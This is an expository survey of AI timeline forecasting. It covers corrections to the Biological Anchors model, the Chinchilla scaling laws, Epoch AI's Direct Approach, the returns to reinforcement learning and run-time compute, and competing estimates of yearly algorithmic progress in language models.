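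By 2026, a central date in the 2050s looked too late to many people who follow AI. Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, looks for the cause. He relies on a 2025 assessment by John Crox, who checked the inputs of Tom Davidson's 2023 version of the model against data from Epoch AI. Davidson had added the possibility that AI speeds up AI research. The table shows the annual growth rates. The assumed figure for physical compute is implied by the other two.

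| | Assumed | Epoch AI's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Physical compute | 2.8 times | 3.6 times |
| Algorithmic progress | 1.3 times | 3.0 times |
| Effective compute | 3.6 times | 10.7 times |

The assumed total of 3.6 is higher than the 2.4 to 2.6 above, perhaps because it includes the rapid increase in spending that Cotra expected before 2025. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for about three-quarters of the gap between 3.6 and 10.7. Most of the rest comes from growth in the length of training runs, which the models did not include.

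Cotra based her figure for algorithmic progress mainly on *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, by Hernandez and Brown. They found that a 2019 image-recognition system needed 44 times less compute to match the accuracy of AlexNet, the leading system in 2012. The compute required halved about every 16 months, which means efficiency grew by a factor of 1.7 a year.

Cotra then lowered this rate from 1.7 to 1.3 because image recognition had simple benchmarks that many researchers were trying to beat, and she thought progress towards a broader goal would be slower. She also wrote that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model. Her adjustment explains roughly a third of the algorithmic error. The rest comes from the study itself, which measured progress towards an accuracy that systems had already reached in 2012. Alexander explains that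 gains can be much larger on hard tasks, where researchers have more left to improve. The comparison of the Transformer with the LSTM showed the same pattern.

Crox found that, with the corrected growth rates, Davidson's version gives a median date of about 2030 for artificial general intelligence, AI that roughly matches human abilities in all areas. The original inputs had given 2043. Alexander concludes that most of Cotra's approach held up, including her assumption that progress would follow compute, and that one badly estimated parameter made the result inaccurate.

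### Objections to the half-defence

The corrected date has not yet been confirmed. Alexander takes 2030 seriously because it matches current opinion, but that opinion could be wrong, and some of the people who hold it have used the Biological Anchors model themselves. Data since 2020 can test the model's assumed growth in effective compute, but can't yet test its more speculative half, the requirement of about 10³⁵ FLOP.

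Choosing which inputs to correct after the fact also makes a model look better than it was. Alexander thinks the horizons may have been off by at least a factor of ten. He argues that this matters little, because the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel, and keeping only the most plausible one barely changes the forecast date. But that also means the elaborate range of anchors contributed little to the central estimate. If the extreme anchors had no sound basis, they cancelled out by luck, a possibility he leaves open.

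Yudkowsky rejected the whole method before the data were available. He distrusted the anchors and expected researchers to find some new approach whose effect a measure of effective compute would not capture. According to Alexander, no such shift has occurred. The closest candidate is the large gains developers began to get around 2024 from letting models work longer on each problem, which he considers too small to matter across twelve orders of magnitude. Critics reply that this change altered how performance scales with compute, the relationship the model relies on. Its defenders answer that longer working time soon becomes expensive, so it can't replace many orders of magnitude of training compute. The dispute is hard to settle because a flexible enough definition of algorithmic progress can include almost any new idea.

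Another early critic, the blogger Nostalgebraist, thought the forecast depended too heavily on Moore's law continuing. Alexander thinks this criticism was mistaken, because Moore's law didn't cause the forecast's error. But Nostalgebraist also noticed that the evidence on algorithms was thin, and warned that a complicated model can depend on one or two rough guesses.

### A wide range around the wrong rate

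Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, pointed out that Cotra's model used probability distributions for the compute requirement but single values for algorithmic progress and the fall in compute prices. Its final range therefore left out much of the uncertainty about both rates, so it gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the present median.

A simplified calculation shows how much this matters. It starts from 10²³ FLOP in 2020 and assumes steady growth without limits. The columns cover a millionfold range in the compute requirement.

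| Annual growth in effective compute | Date for 10³² FLOP | Date for 10³⁵ FLOP | Date for 10³⁸ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 times, as assumed | 2036 | 2042 | 2047 |
| 5.3 times, with the fastest algorithmic progress in Cotra's sources | 2032 | 2037 | 2041 |
| 10.7 times, as Epoch AI estimates | 2029 | 2032 | 2035 |

Every date in the first row is later than every date in the last row. A forecaster who allowed for uncertainty in the requirement but fixed growth at 3.6 would have produced an eleven-year range that contained none of the three corrected dates.

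Putting a range on algorithmic progress would have helped, but possibly not enough. Besides the image-recognition study, Cotra cited a survey of six other fields in which the compute needed for a fixed result halved every 13 to 36 months, a gain of 1.3 to 1.9 times a year. A range taken directly from these rates would still have excluded the later estimate of 3.0. To include it, she would have had to allow that all her sources might have measured the wrong kind of progress.

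## Scaling experiments on neural networks

Developers can measure the direct effect of compute by experiment. They train many language models that differ only in size and in how much text they learn from, record each model's prediction error, and fit a curve to the results. They choose the compute themselves, so unlike brain size in human evolution, it doesn't grow alongside better algorithms.

### The Chinchilla formula

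Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, describe the best-known experiment of this kind. They trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, pieces of text that average about three-quarters of a word. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, so

compute = 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. With a fixed budget, a developer has to choose between a larger model and more text. Hoffmann and colleagues set nine budgets, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, and trained models of many sizes with each one. For every budget, some intermediate size gave the lowest loss. The best size and the best amount of text grew at about the same rate, so a developer with ten times the compute should use about 3.2 times as much of each.

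An earlier study by Kaplan and colleagues recommended making the model 5.5 times larger and using only 1.8 times as much text for ten times the compute. Hoffmann and colleagues attribute the difference partly to Kaplan's use of one training schedule for all models, which made training on less text look worse than it was. The measured effect of added compute therefore depends on what else experimenters hold fixed, even when they control the compute.

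They then tested their result at a much larger scale. Training Gopher, an existing model with 280 billion parameters, had taken about 190 times the largest of the nine compute budgets. With the same compute, they trained Chinchilla, which had a quarter of the parameters, on more than four times as much text. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks.

Their formula for the loss is

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

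L is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. E is the loss that would remain with a model of unlimited size and unlimited training text, because no model can predict text perfectly. A/N^a is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^b is the extra loss from limited training text. The exponents a and b determine how quickly these two terms shrink as N and D grow.

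*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) re-estimated the formula from 240 data points recovered from the colours in a published chart. The original fitting program had stopped too early, and the published values were rounded too heavily. Confidence intervals as narrow as the original ones would have required about 600,000 training runs. The table applies the original and re-estimated values to Chinchilla's budget of 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP, assuming the best split between model size and amount of training text.

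| | Original values | Re-estimated values |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| Exponents a and b | 0.34 and 0.28 | 0.35 and 0.37 |
| Loss at Chinchilla's budget | 1.92 | 1.97 |
| Loss with ten times the compute | 1.85 | 1.92 |
| Fall in the loss above E | 30% | 34% |

Ten times the compute removes about a third of the loss above E, but only about 3% of the total loss.

The advice on splitting compute has held up better than the predictions of loss. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirmed the advice after varying the original analysis in several ways. But *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the formula's predictions became less accurate as the compute gap widened between the models used to fit it and the models being predicted. This second finding matters more to forecasters, who usually want to know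 about systems far larger than any in the experiment.

### Why loss does not determine capability

Loss is an average over all kinds of text, so a large gain in one skill may barely change it. Suppose one token in a thousand is the answer to an arithmetic problem, and the probability a model assigns to the right answer rises from 1% to 90%. The average loss falls by ln(90) ÷ 1,000, or about 0.0045, which is less than a tenth of the fall produced by a tenfold increase in compute.

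A test's scoring can also make steady improvement look like a jump. Suppose a task has ten steps and a model earns credit only if it gets all of them right. As its success rate on each step rises from 50% to 70% to 90%, its score rises from 0.1% to 3% to 35%. With partial credit for each step, the same progress would look steady. But the jump is real for someone who needs the final answer, because a calculation with one wrong step is usually useless.

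Better scoring measures reduce the irregularity but don't eliminate it, according to the review in *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026). Performance on some tasks gets worse as models grow, and on others it gets worse before it gets better.

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalysed existing attempts to predict task performance from loss. They found that, after a suitable transformation, a straight line fit closely in only 39% of cases. Apparently harmless changes to the set-up could change the trend completely. Some of the other 61% may still have been predictable, but with a curve instead of a straight line.

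Task accuracy is hard to predict partly because averaging the loss across tokens discards useful information. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trained a neural network to predict accuracy from the losses on individual tokens. Across 66 tasks, the network did 44% better on average than standard S-shaped curves. Such a predictor may be more accurate, but it doesn't give forecasters a simple rate to apply to the next tenfold increase in compute.

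*Small-Scale Experiments* cites a 2025 result by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that loss tracks capability across changes in model size and design, as long as the training data stay the same. A developer can therefore use small models to predict the capability of a larger one trained on the same data. Forecasters looking several years ahead can't rely on this, because developers keep changing their training data.

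### The Direct Approach

Epoch AI's Direct Approach uses loss, without translating it into benchmark scores, to estimate how much text a model could write before a judge could tell that no human wrote it. *Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (Barnett and Besiroglu, 2023) derives this amount from the model's loss above the irreducible loss, E.

Imagine an ideal judge who knows exactly how likely both the model and a human would be to write any given text. L − E is the average amount of evidence about the author that this judge gains from each token. As the model improves, each token reveals less, so the judge needs more of them. For a judge who wants to be 90% confident, the formula works out at roughly

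tokens needed = 1.76 × slowdown ÷ (L − E)

where the slowdown is how many times more text a human judge needs than an ideal one. Nobody had measured it, so Epoch AI polled its own staff and used a median of 53. With the re-estimated loss formula, Chinchilla's L − E is 0.157. An ideal judge would need about 11 tokens of its writing and a human judge about 600.

Epoch AI based its standard for transformative AI on the length of a scientific paper, about 5,600 tokens. For a human judge to need that much text to tell a model's writing from a human's, the model's reducible loss, L − E, must fall to about 0.017. With the algorithms of the original experiment, this would take about 10³¹ FLOP using the original Chinchilla values and 2 × 10²⁹ using the re-estimated ones.

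The result is an upper limit because imitating an expert perfectly is harder than matching the expert's ability. A Go program can beat every human while playing moves no human would choose. If a model's papers are as good as a scientist's in every respect a judge could check, the model must be able to do the work, but a system that uses less compute might do equally good science without imitating the scientist.

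The limit assumes that the scaling law holds across many more orders of magnitude and applies to scientific papers, even though Hoffmann and colleagues measured it on general text. The required gap of 0.017 is smaller than the standard error of 0.03 in the re-estimate of E, so a small mistake in E could greatly change the limit. The method also assumes that a model able to write a research paper can do research, but a model could describe an experiment convincingly without being able to run one.

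The limit is also sensitive to the two quantities that Epoch AI chose by judgement. With the re-estimated values, convincing a judge for ten times as long takes about 400,000 times as much compute. Epoch AI gave the slowdown a 70% chance of lying between about 10 and 290. Varying the slowdown alone across that range changes the compute requirement by a factor of more than 100 million.

Epoch AI's forecast based on this method assigned transformative AI a probability of 57% by 2030 and 85% by 2050. Epoch AI had lowered the compute requirement, for example from 10³² to 10³⁰ FLOP, to bring it closer to a central estimate, so these probabilities are not pure upper limits. It presented them as the output of a simple model rather than its overall view.

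Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting* tested a version of the model with a median date of 2033. Requiring ten times as much convincing text moved the median to 2057. Assuming human judges need only two to five times as much text as ideal judges moved it to 2076. In a related version of the code, the re-estimated Chinchilla values lowered the median compute requirement from 10³⁶ to 10³⁴ FLOP and brought the median date forward from 2054 to 2044.

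Unlike the Biological Anchors method, this one makes testable predictions about existing models. Barnett and Besiroglu proposed showing volunteers a text one word at a time and recording when they became 90% confident about who wrote it. They also suggested comparing calculated limits for chess and Go with the compute that programs actually needed. They had done neither when they published, so the formula was untested.

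### Whether leaders keep their advantage

In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Gundlach and colleagues use a similar loss formula to argue that developers with very large budgets will eventually have little advantage over those with small ones. They compare a leading developer with one that always spends $1,000 on training. Both benefit from better hardware, which gives 1.4 times as much compute per dollar each year, and from better algorithms, which multiply its value by 2.8. Only the leader also increases its spending, by a factor of about 3.6 a year. Effective compute therefore grows 14-fold a year for the leader and 3.9-fold for the small developer. After t years, the gap between them is

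gap in loss = 1070 × C^(−0.155) × (3.9^(−0.155t) − 14^(−0.155t))

where C is the 10²⁰ FLOP that $1,000 buys at the start. The table also shows how many times longer a text the leader's model could write before a judge detected it, using the measure from the Direct Approach.

| Years | Leader's compute relative to the small developer's | Gap in loss | Ratio of convincing text lengths |
|---|---|---|---|
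| 1 | 3.6 times | 0.12 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 45 times | 0.20 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 340,000 times | 0.09 | 7 |
| 20 | 110 billion times | 0.01 | 52 |

The gap in loss peaks after a little over three years and then shrinks towards zero, because both developers are approaching the same minimum, E. But the leader's advantage in the length of convincing text keeps growing. The capability score that Ho and colleagues use rises by the same amount with each tenfold increase in compute, and on that score the leader would pull ahead by about 0.2 units every year. Under the same assumptions, whether the gap closes or widens therefore depends on how one measures capability.

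A follow-up paper, *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), also finds that the gap in loss between leading and small developers shrinks, while on some other measures the leaders extend their advantage indefinitely. Measures with a maximum value favour small developers because the leaders eventually run out of room to improve.

This makes the evidence in the original paper hard to interpret. Gundlach and colleagues compared the best models with the best ones that cost $0.50 to $1 per million tokens to run. The gap between them on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, had closed quickly. But the test has a maximum score, so the gap could close even if the best models were pulling ahead on harder work. The main argument concerns training budgets, and there they had to use parameter count as a rough substitute for compute. Those data were inconclusive, though the gap appeared steady or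 widening.

The paper raises several objections to its own argument. A tiny difference in loss may hide an important skill, such as arithmetic. In direct competition, a small advantage can decide who wins, so a leader with ever more compute might keep pulling ahead. The paper's model also assumes that AI systems keep learning from a fixed body of human text, which is no longer true of systems that learn from their own attempts at problems.

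The assumption that everyone benefits equally from better algorithms may also be wrong. Leading developers can keep their methods secret, and some improvements help large models more than small ones. If the small developer's algorithms improved more slowly, the gap in loss would take longer to close.

### Reinforcement learning

The scaling laws above describe pre-training, in which a model learns to predict existing text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fits the share of problems solved to an S-shaped curve:

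share solved = start + (ceiling − start) ÷ (1 + (midpoint ÷ C)^steepness)

C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, and the midpoint is the amount at which the model has made half of its possible gain. Suppose the share of problems solved starts at 20%, with a ceiling of 80% and a steepness of 1. The model then solves 25% of the problems with a tenth of the midpoint compute, 50% at the midpoint, 75% with ten times the midpoint, and 79% with a hundred times the midpoint.

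The fits leave out roughly the first 1,500 hours of processor time in training because including them made the fits less stable. The test problems were the same kind as the training problems, so the curve doesn't show how much the model improved at other work.

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares this curve with a straight line in the logarithm of compute, which has no ceiling. Both fitted the observed range almost perfectly. In the example above, a straight line through the first three points would predict 99% at a hundred times the midpoint compute, compared with 79% for the S-shaped curve. Developers may have to train for a long time to tell which is right, because the curve usually levels off late. Predictions were highly reliable for up to twice the compute in mathematics, but more variable in coding and planning. On a logarithmic scale, a doubling is less than a third of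 a tenfold increase, so these tests cover only a small part of the range that matters to forecasters.

### Longer reasoning and its cost

Developers can also use more compute at run time, by letting a finished model generate more tokens as it reasons. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale*, Toby Ord (2025) compared the returns to run-time compute and to reinforcement learning, using OpenAI's published charts for its reasoning models. On AIME, a mathematics contest, using 100 times as much run-time compute raised the o1 model's score from about 20% to 80%. Using 100 times as much compute for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% through reinforcement learning would take 10,000 times the compute.

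A later chart that included o1's successor, o3, showed a similar slope, from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase. Ord also found that o3, which had roughly ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1, could match it with about a third of the tokens. This fits his estimate that a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning is worth about a threefold increase in run-time compute.

Scaling up reinforcement learning was cheap at first because developers had used so little of it. In Ord's example, reinforcement learning initially adds 1% to the cost of pre-training. Using ten times as much adds 10%, so the total cost rises by only about 9%. Once a developer spends as much on reinforcement learning as on pre-training, another tenfold increase multiplies the total cost by 5.5. Ord thought xAI had reached this point with its Grok 4 model in 2025 and that other leading developers were close.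 He concluded that most further gains would have to come from longer reasoning, which developers pay for every time someone uses the model.

Ord also estimates how much more reinforcement learning would match the jump from one GPT generation to the next, which took about 100 times as much pre-training. He assumes that a 100-fold increase in training is equivalent to a 1,000-fold increase in run-time compute, which in turn is equivalent to a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning. This estimate is very uncertain. In Jones's experiments with Hex, a tenfold increase in training replaced about a 15-fold increase in search, so a 100-fold increase would replace about a 225-fold increase. With that figure, Ord's method gives about a 50,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning instead of a millionfold one.

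Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* (2026) agrees that more run-time compute is often the more efficient choice for tasks a model can already solve. But it describes the evidence on reinforcement learning as thin, because OpenAI's charts contain few points and one version has no numbers on the compute axis. The returns also depend on the algorithm. In one much smaller study, the slope was more than twice as steep with a newer method as with an older one.

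Epoch AI also argues that high running costs don't last. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to reach 27% on FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million to reach the same score, at roughly a third of the total cost. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed level of capability falls very roughly five- to tenfold a year, but cautions that smaller, cheaper models may do better on benchmarks than in real use. The fall is partly due to better algorithms and hardware, so it doesn't contradict Ord's estimate of what extra compute achieves with a given model.

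Another reply, Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, argues that gains should count as run-time scaling only if they raise the cost of the AI's work relative to the cost of paying a person to do it. If a task takes a person ten times as long and an AI system ten times as many tokens, the system is no less economical than before.

This reply matters for time horizons because longer tasks need more tokens. In *The Scaling Sequence discussion thread with Toby Ord*, Ord says he wouldn't be surprised if METR's time horizons kept rising partly because developers spent more on run-time compute. A measure that ignores cost would then show little sign of the slowdown he expects. Even unlimited spending may bring only limited gains, since *Two AI Metrics Diverged* reports sharply diminishing returns to run-time compute on METR's measure, even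 though a time horizon has no maximum value.

### Three kinds of compute

Anyone forecasting the effect of ten times the compute therefore has to specify whether that is pre-training, reinforcement learning or run-time compute. The AIME figures in the table come from Ord's analysis and apply only to the middle of the range, where scores rise fastest.

| Kind of compute | Gain from a tenfold increase | When the developer pays |
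|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | About a third less loss above E | Once per model |
| Reinforcement learning | About 16 percentage points on AIME | Once per model |
| Run-time | About 30 percentage points on AIME | Each time someone uses the model |

The Chinchilla formula, the Direct Approach and the main argument of *Meek Models* all concern pre-training. They don't show what a developer would gain by spending the same compute on reinforcement learning, which also counts as training compute. Predicting capability from a count of the world's chips is harder still, because developers can use extra chips to serve more customers without making any model more capable.

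Different uses of compute also grow at different rates. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while compute capacity grew only 2.6-fold. A forecaster who applied a pre-training law to the larger figure would be combining growth in the capacity to run agents with the returns to pre-training compute.

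## Compute and algorithms in the record of language models

Developers changed the compute, data and methods with almost every generation of released language models, so the effects of each are harder to separate than in a controlled scaling experiment. Researchers must make an assumption about at least one of them to estimate how much each contributed. Estimates of the yearly fall in the training compute needed for a given result range from about twofold to sixtyfold. Most of these estimates include better training data in algorithmic progress.

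### Progress in predicting text

For several years the standard estimate was about threefold a year. It comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, who compared 231 models from 2012 to 2023 on how well they predicted the same few collections of text. They started from the Chinchilla formula and assumed that parameters and tokens both became more useful at a constant yearly rate:

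effective parameters = parameters × exp(g × years)

effective tokens = tokens × exp(h × years)

The fitted values of g and h best explain why later models had a lower loss than earlier models of the same size trained on the same amount of text. The compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval: 4.5 to 14.3 months), a 2.7-fold gain in efficiency each year. A similar rate exposed the error in the Biological Anchors forecast.

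From 2014 to 2023, the estimate implies a 22,000-fold gain from algorithms, while physical compute grew about a millionfold. On a logarithmic scale, compute accounts for 58% of the growth in effective compute. Ho and colleagues also averaged each factor's contribution over the different orders in which the factors could have improved, so the result does not depend on an arbitrary choice of order, as the chess comparisons did. By this method, larger models and more data account for 60 to 95% of the improvement in performance.

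The data don't directly show a 22,000-fold gain. Compute also grew as algorithms improved, so their effects are hard to separate, just as the effects of experience and time couldn't be separated in industries that grew steadily. The preferred version of the model assumes that better algorithms have the same effect as multiplying compute by a constant factor at every scale, but versions in which they change how steeply performance rises with compute fitted nearly as well.

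Parker Whitfill, who co-wrote the model of a compute slowdown, found another problem with the method, which treats all developers as equally good on any given date, although some have better algorithms and data than others. Anson Ho, the first author, calls this objection potentially "devastating" in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, because the true growth rate could be up to nine times lower than estimated.

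### Progress on benchmarks

In the 2025 Rosetta Stone study, Ho and colleagues measured progress with a capability score instead of prediction error. They estimated the effect of compute from three Llama families and subtracted it from the scores of other models. The remainder, which reflects methods and data, grew by 0.297 units a year among the best models.

To express this as a reduction in compute, they divided it by 0.168, the number of units a model gains when its compute rises by a factor of e (about 2.7). The result is 1.77, and exp(1.77) is about 6, so the compute needed for a given score fell by a factor of about 6 each year.

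The estimated yearly gain from algorithms depends heavily on which Llama family is used to estimate the effect of compute. Llama 2 gives a fourfold gain and Llama 3.1 a twentyfold one, and the full range runs from 1 to 50. A smaller effect of compute raises the estimate because more of the improvement is then attributed to algorithms, and because matching each unit of that improvement would take more compute. Ho and colleagues distrusted the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to exclude it.

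The central estimate is twice the earlier one partly because the two studies measure different things. Developers can raise benchmark scores by choosing data that resemble the tasks, or by training a pretrained model to follow instructions. Neither method does much to improve a model's ability to predict the next word of a Wikipedia article. The benchmark data also include more recent models. But the ranges of the two estimates overlap so much that the difference could be mostly noise.

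Another approach holds compute constant and compares models from different years. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used the same amount of training compute as GPT-3 but does substantially better on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Epoch AI calculates a gain of two- to fivefold a year from this pair. The comparison can't show how much of the gain came from better methods, better data, or imitating larger models.

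### Catching up with earlier models

The highest estimate is for how quickly the training compute needed to reproduce an existing capability falls. It comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a study by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of advanced AI. The study uses models from 2023 to 2025 and an index that averages ten benchmarks. For each of a series of scores, it draws a line through the models that reached that score with less training compute than any before them. The median slope is a 16-fold fall in required compute each year, and a weighted average is 57-fold, which the title rounds to 60.

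The individual slopes vary widely. At a score of 20, the requirement fell about ninefold a year, but at 45 it fell at a rate of 30,000-fold a year, based on six models released within seven months. Leaving out the score of 45 lowers the weighted average from 57 to about 25 but barely changes the median. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* notes that estimates for image recognition also depend heavily on the chosen target.

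In the discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a critic suspected that two large and inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, had produced the high figures. Removing them left the median at 16 and lowered the average to 44, and the critic withdrew the claim. The remaining objections were that developers increasingly tune their models to benchmarks and that reasoning models move some of the compute from training to run time. Still, the critic agreed that threefold was too low for catch-up and predicted roughly a 13-fold fall over the following year.

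Catching up can be much easier than advancing the frontier, because a developer can train a small model on the outputs of a large one, a method called distillation. According to Epoch AI, DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the original BERT model's capabilities and took about 3% as much compute to train. This reduction of more than thirtyfold leaves out the compute used to train BERT. Distillation also doesn't let a developer with as much compute as BERT used build a model thirty times better. A fast rate of catch-up is therefore better evidence of how quickly capabilities spread than of how quickly the best models improve.

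| Estimate | Held constant | What the researchers measured | Yearly saving in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Prediction error | Effect of publication date, after allowing for size and data | About 3 times |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Effect of compute, from Llama models | Remaining growth in the capability score | About 6 times (1 to 50) |
| MIRI, 2025 | Benchmark score | Fall in the lowest training compute that reaches it | 16 to 60 times |

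After reviewing these and other estimates, Anson Ho's best guess was tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true value is between twofold and 50-fold. His guess includes improvements in post-training, the stages of training after a model has learned to predict text. Public data on post-training are scarce.

### Taking the improvements apart

These studies treat any improvement that compute doesn't explain as algorithmic progress. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues instead tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain with known inventions. They ran ablations on a small modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replacing one component at a time with an alternative and measuring how much more compute the altered model needed to reach the same loss.

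| Component | Saving in compute from the better version |
|---|---|
| Normalisation, which keeps signals in the network within a stable range | 1.87 times |
| Optimiser, the rule for adjusting parameters during training | 1.67 times |
| How the network represents word order | 1.44 times |
| Activation function, which transforms signals between layers | 1.17 times |
| Schedule for the size of each training step | Less than 1.05 times |

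These savings did not multiply when combined. Reverting four components together should have raised the compute requirement 3.55-fold, but raised it only 1.33-fold. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that components from the same period work best together, so replacing one alone exaggerates its importance. For the full change from the LSTM to the modern Transformer, the separate results implied a 21.7-fold saving, but the measured saving was only 7.9-fold. Adding published estimates for other methods and better data brought the total to about 76-fold, still 290 times too small to explain the 22,000-fold figure.

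Most of the missing gain appeared when researchers trained LSTMs and Transformers at many sizes. Early and modern Transformers improved with compute at almost the same rate, so the refinements since 2017 reduce the compute needed by a roughly constant factor. Transformers improved faster than LSTMs, so their advantage grows with compute. By extrapolation, switching from LSTMs to early Transformers reduced the compute needed by a factor of 352 at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical amount of training compute for notable models in 2023.

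The change from Kaplan's advice on model size to Chinchilla's reduced the compute needed by another factor of 3.7, and this saving also grows with scale at large budgets. All other changes contributed a factor of 2.6. Together, the changes give a gain of about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year since 2012. On a logarithmic scale, the two changes whose benefit grows with compute account for 88% of the total gain.

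The total is much less certain than the individual measurements. Epoch AI points out that the LSTM experiments used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude. Changing the measured difference in slope by 25% in either direction changes the total from 3,360 to 485 or 35,860. LSTMs might also have scaled better if researchers had tuned them for as many years as they tuned Transformers. It is more certain that the two scale-dependent changes account for most of the total. They still did under these variations, and MIT FutureTech, the laboratory behind the study, had reported a similar share of 91% from an earlier version at 2025 levels of compute.

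### When better methods need more compute

When an algorithm's benefit grows with scale, credit for progress cannot be divided cleanly between algorithms and compute. Suppose a developer can use an old or a new method, in a small training run or one with 100 times the compute. The scores in this example are invented.

| | Small run | Run with 100 times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| Old method | 10 | 14 |
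| New method | 12 | 18 |

Moving from the old method in a small run to the new method in a large run adds 8 points. More compute alone would add 4, and the new method alone would add 2. The other 2 points appear only when the developer has both, and no one can measure how much of them is due to each.

The example also shows how efficiency can seem to rise without any new invention. The old method gains 2 points for each tenfold increase in compute, so it needs 10 times the compute of the small run to match the new method's score of 12 there. To match the new method's 18 points in the large run, it would need 10,000 times the compute of the small run, or 100 times that of the large one. The new method's advantage over the old one therefore grows from 10-fold to 100-fold only because the developer trained a larger model.

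The apparent progress disappears when the reference model is newer. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the same series of increasingly large Transformers gains 63% a year in efficiency relative to LSTMs but nothing relative to a standard Transformer.

For a developer who already uses the new method, the whole increase from 12 to 18 is a direct response to compute. An estimate that uses the old method as its baseline attributes part of this increase to algorithms. Comparisons within Llama families avoid this mistake because all the models are Transformers. The example also shows that the direct response depends on the method, since a tenfold increase in compute adds 2 points with the old method and 3 with the new one.

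Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) uses figures from the first version of the Gundlach study to estimate that algorithmic efficiency rose 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025, with compute growing as it did. If training runs had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, efficiency would have risen only 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months instead of every 7. Nearly all of that smaller gain would have come from the switch to Transformers.

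Even this may understate the role of scale. Gundlach and colleagues treated mixture-of-experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each token, as a constant twofold saving in compute. Forethought cites two studies in which the saving grows with scale. One estimates a 7-fold saving at 10²² FLOP, and the other a 20-fold saving at 10²⁰ FLOP. The evidence on reinforcement learning is weaker. A model has to solve some problems before training can reinforce its successes, so the method probably works poorly in very small models, but nobody has measured how its benefit changes with compute.

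Compute can therefore speed up algorithmic progress even if developers run no extra experiments. Larger training runs make existing inventions more valuable and make it easier to recognise useful methods that look unpromising in small tests. Both effects count towards the total response to added compute. Forethought cautions that the past is an uncertain guide to these effects. If larger scales make new kinds of improvement possible, a developer who stopped scaling up at a very large scale might still have many improvements left to find.

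### Better data and a sceptical account

Some of what these studies call algorithmic progress may come from better data. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge argues that a large fraction of it does, though he bases this on experience and offers little detailed evidence. Developers have moved from raw web pages to heavily filtered text, material by paid experts, and model-generated text.

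Epoch AI points out that a tenfold gain in efficiency each year would imply a millionfold gain over the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, yet the two models have fairly similar designs. This suggests that data may explain part of the difference. But some studies tried to exclude models trained on other models' output and still found very fast progress, so data may not explain all of it.

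*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), a forum post whose author claims no expertise in training language models, is more sceptical. It estimates that, apart from Transformers and the Chinchilla correction, improvements to the core learning algorithm have raised training efficiency less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year. As a check, the author looks at nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests and costs $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 seven years earlier.

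The post divides this 600-fold fall into a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 8 from better data, 5 from better learning algorithms and 2.5 from software that uses the chips more efficiently. The author chose these factors so that they multiply to 600. They show that cost can fall a lot even when learning algorithms improve slowly, but they don't measure how fast the algorithms improved.

One commenter objected that Gundlach and colleagues had tested only six innovations, while recent models such as DeepSeek-V3 use many more. A member of the Gundlach team replied that the study was meant to explain progress only up to 2023. The same commenter noted that Gopher, a 2021 model, matched two model families from 2023 on one reasoning test while using about a tenth of their compute. The commenter saw this as a sign of better methods, but the post's author suspected better data, since Gopher was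 trained on far more books. Nobody in the exchange had evidence to decide between these explanations.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index since 2024

The Epoch Capabilities Index is a rescaled version of the Rosetta Stone score that is updated as new models appear. It offers a test because the relation between compute and capability seems to have changed. Ho and colleagues found that the best score rose by 0.35 units a year until April 2024 and by 0.69 units a year after that.

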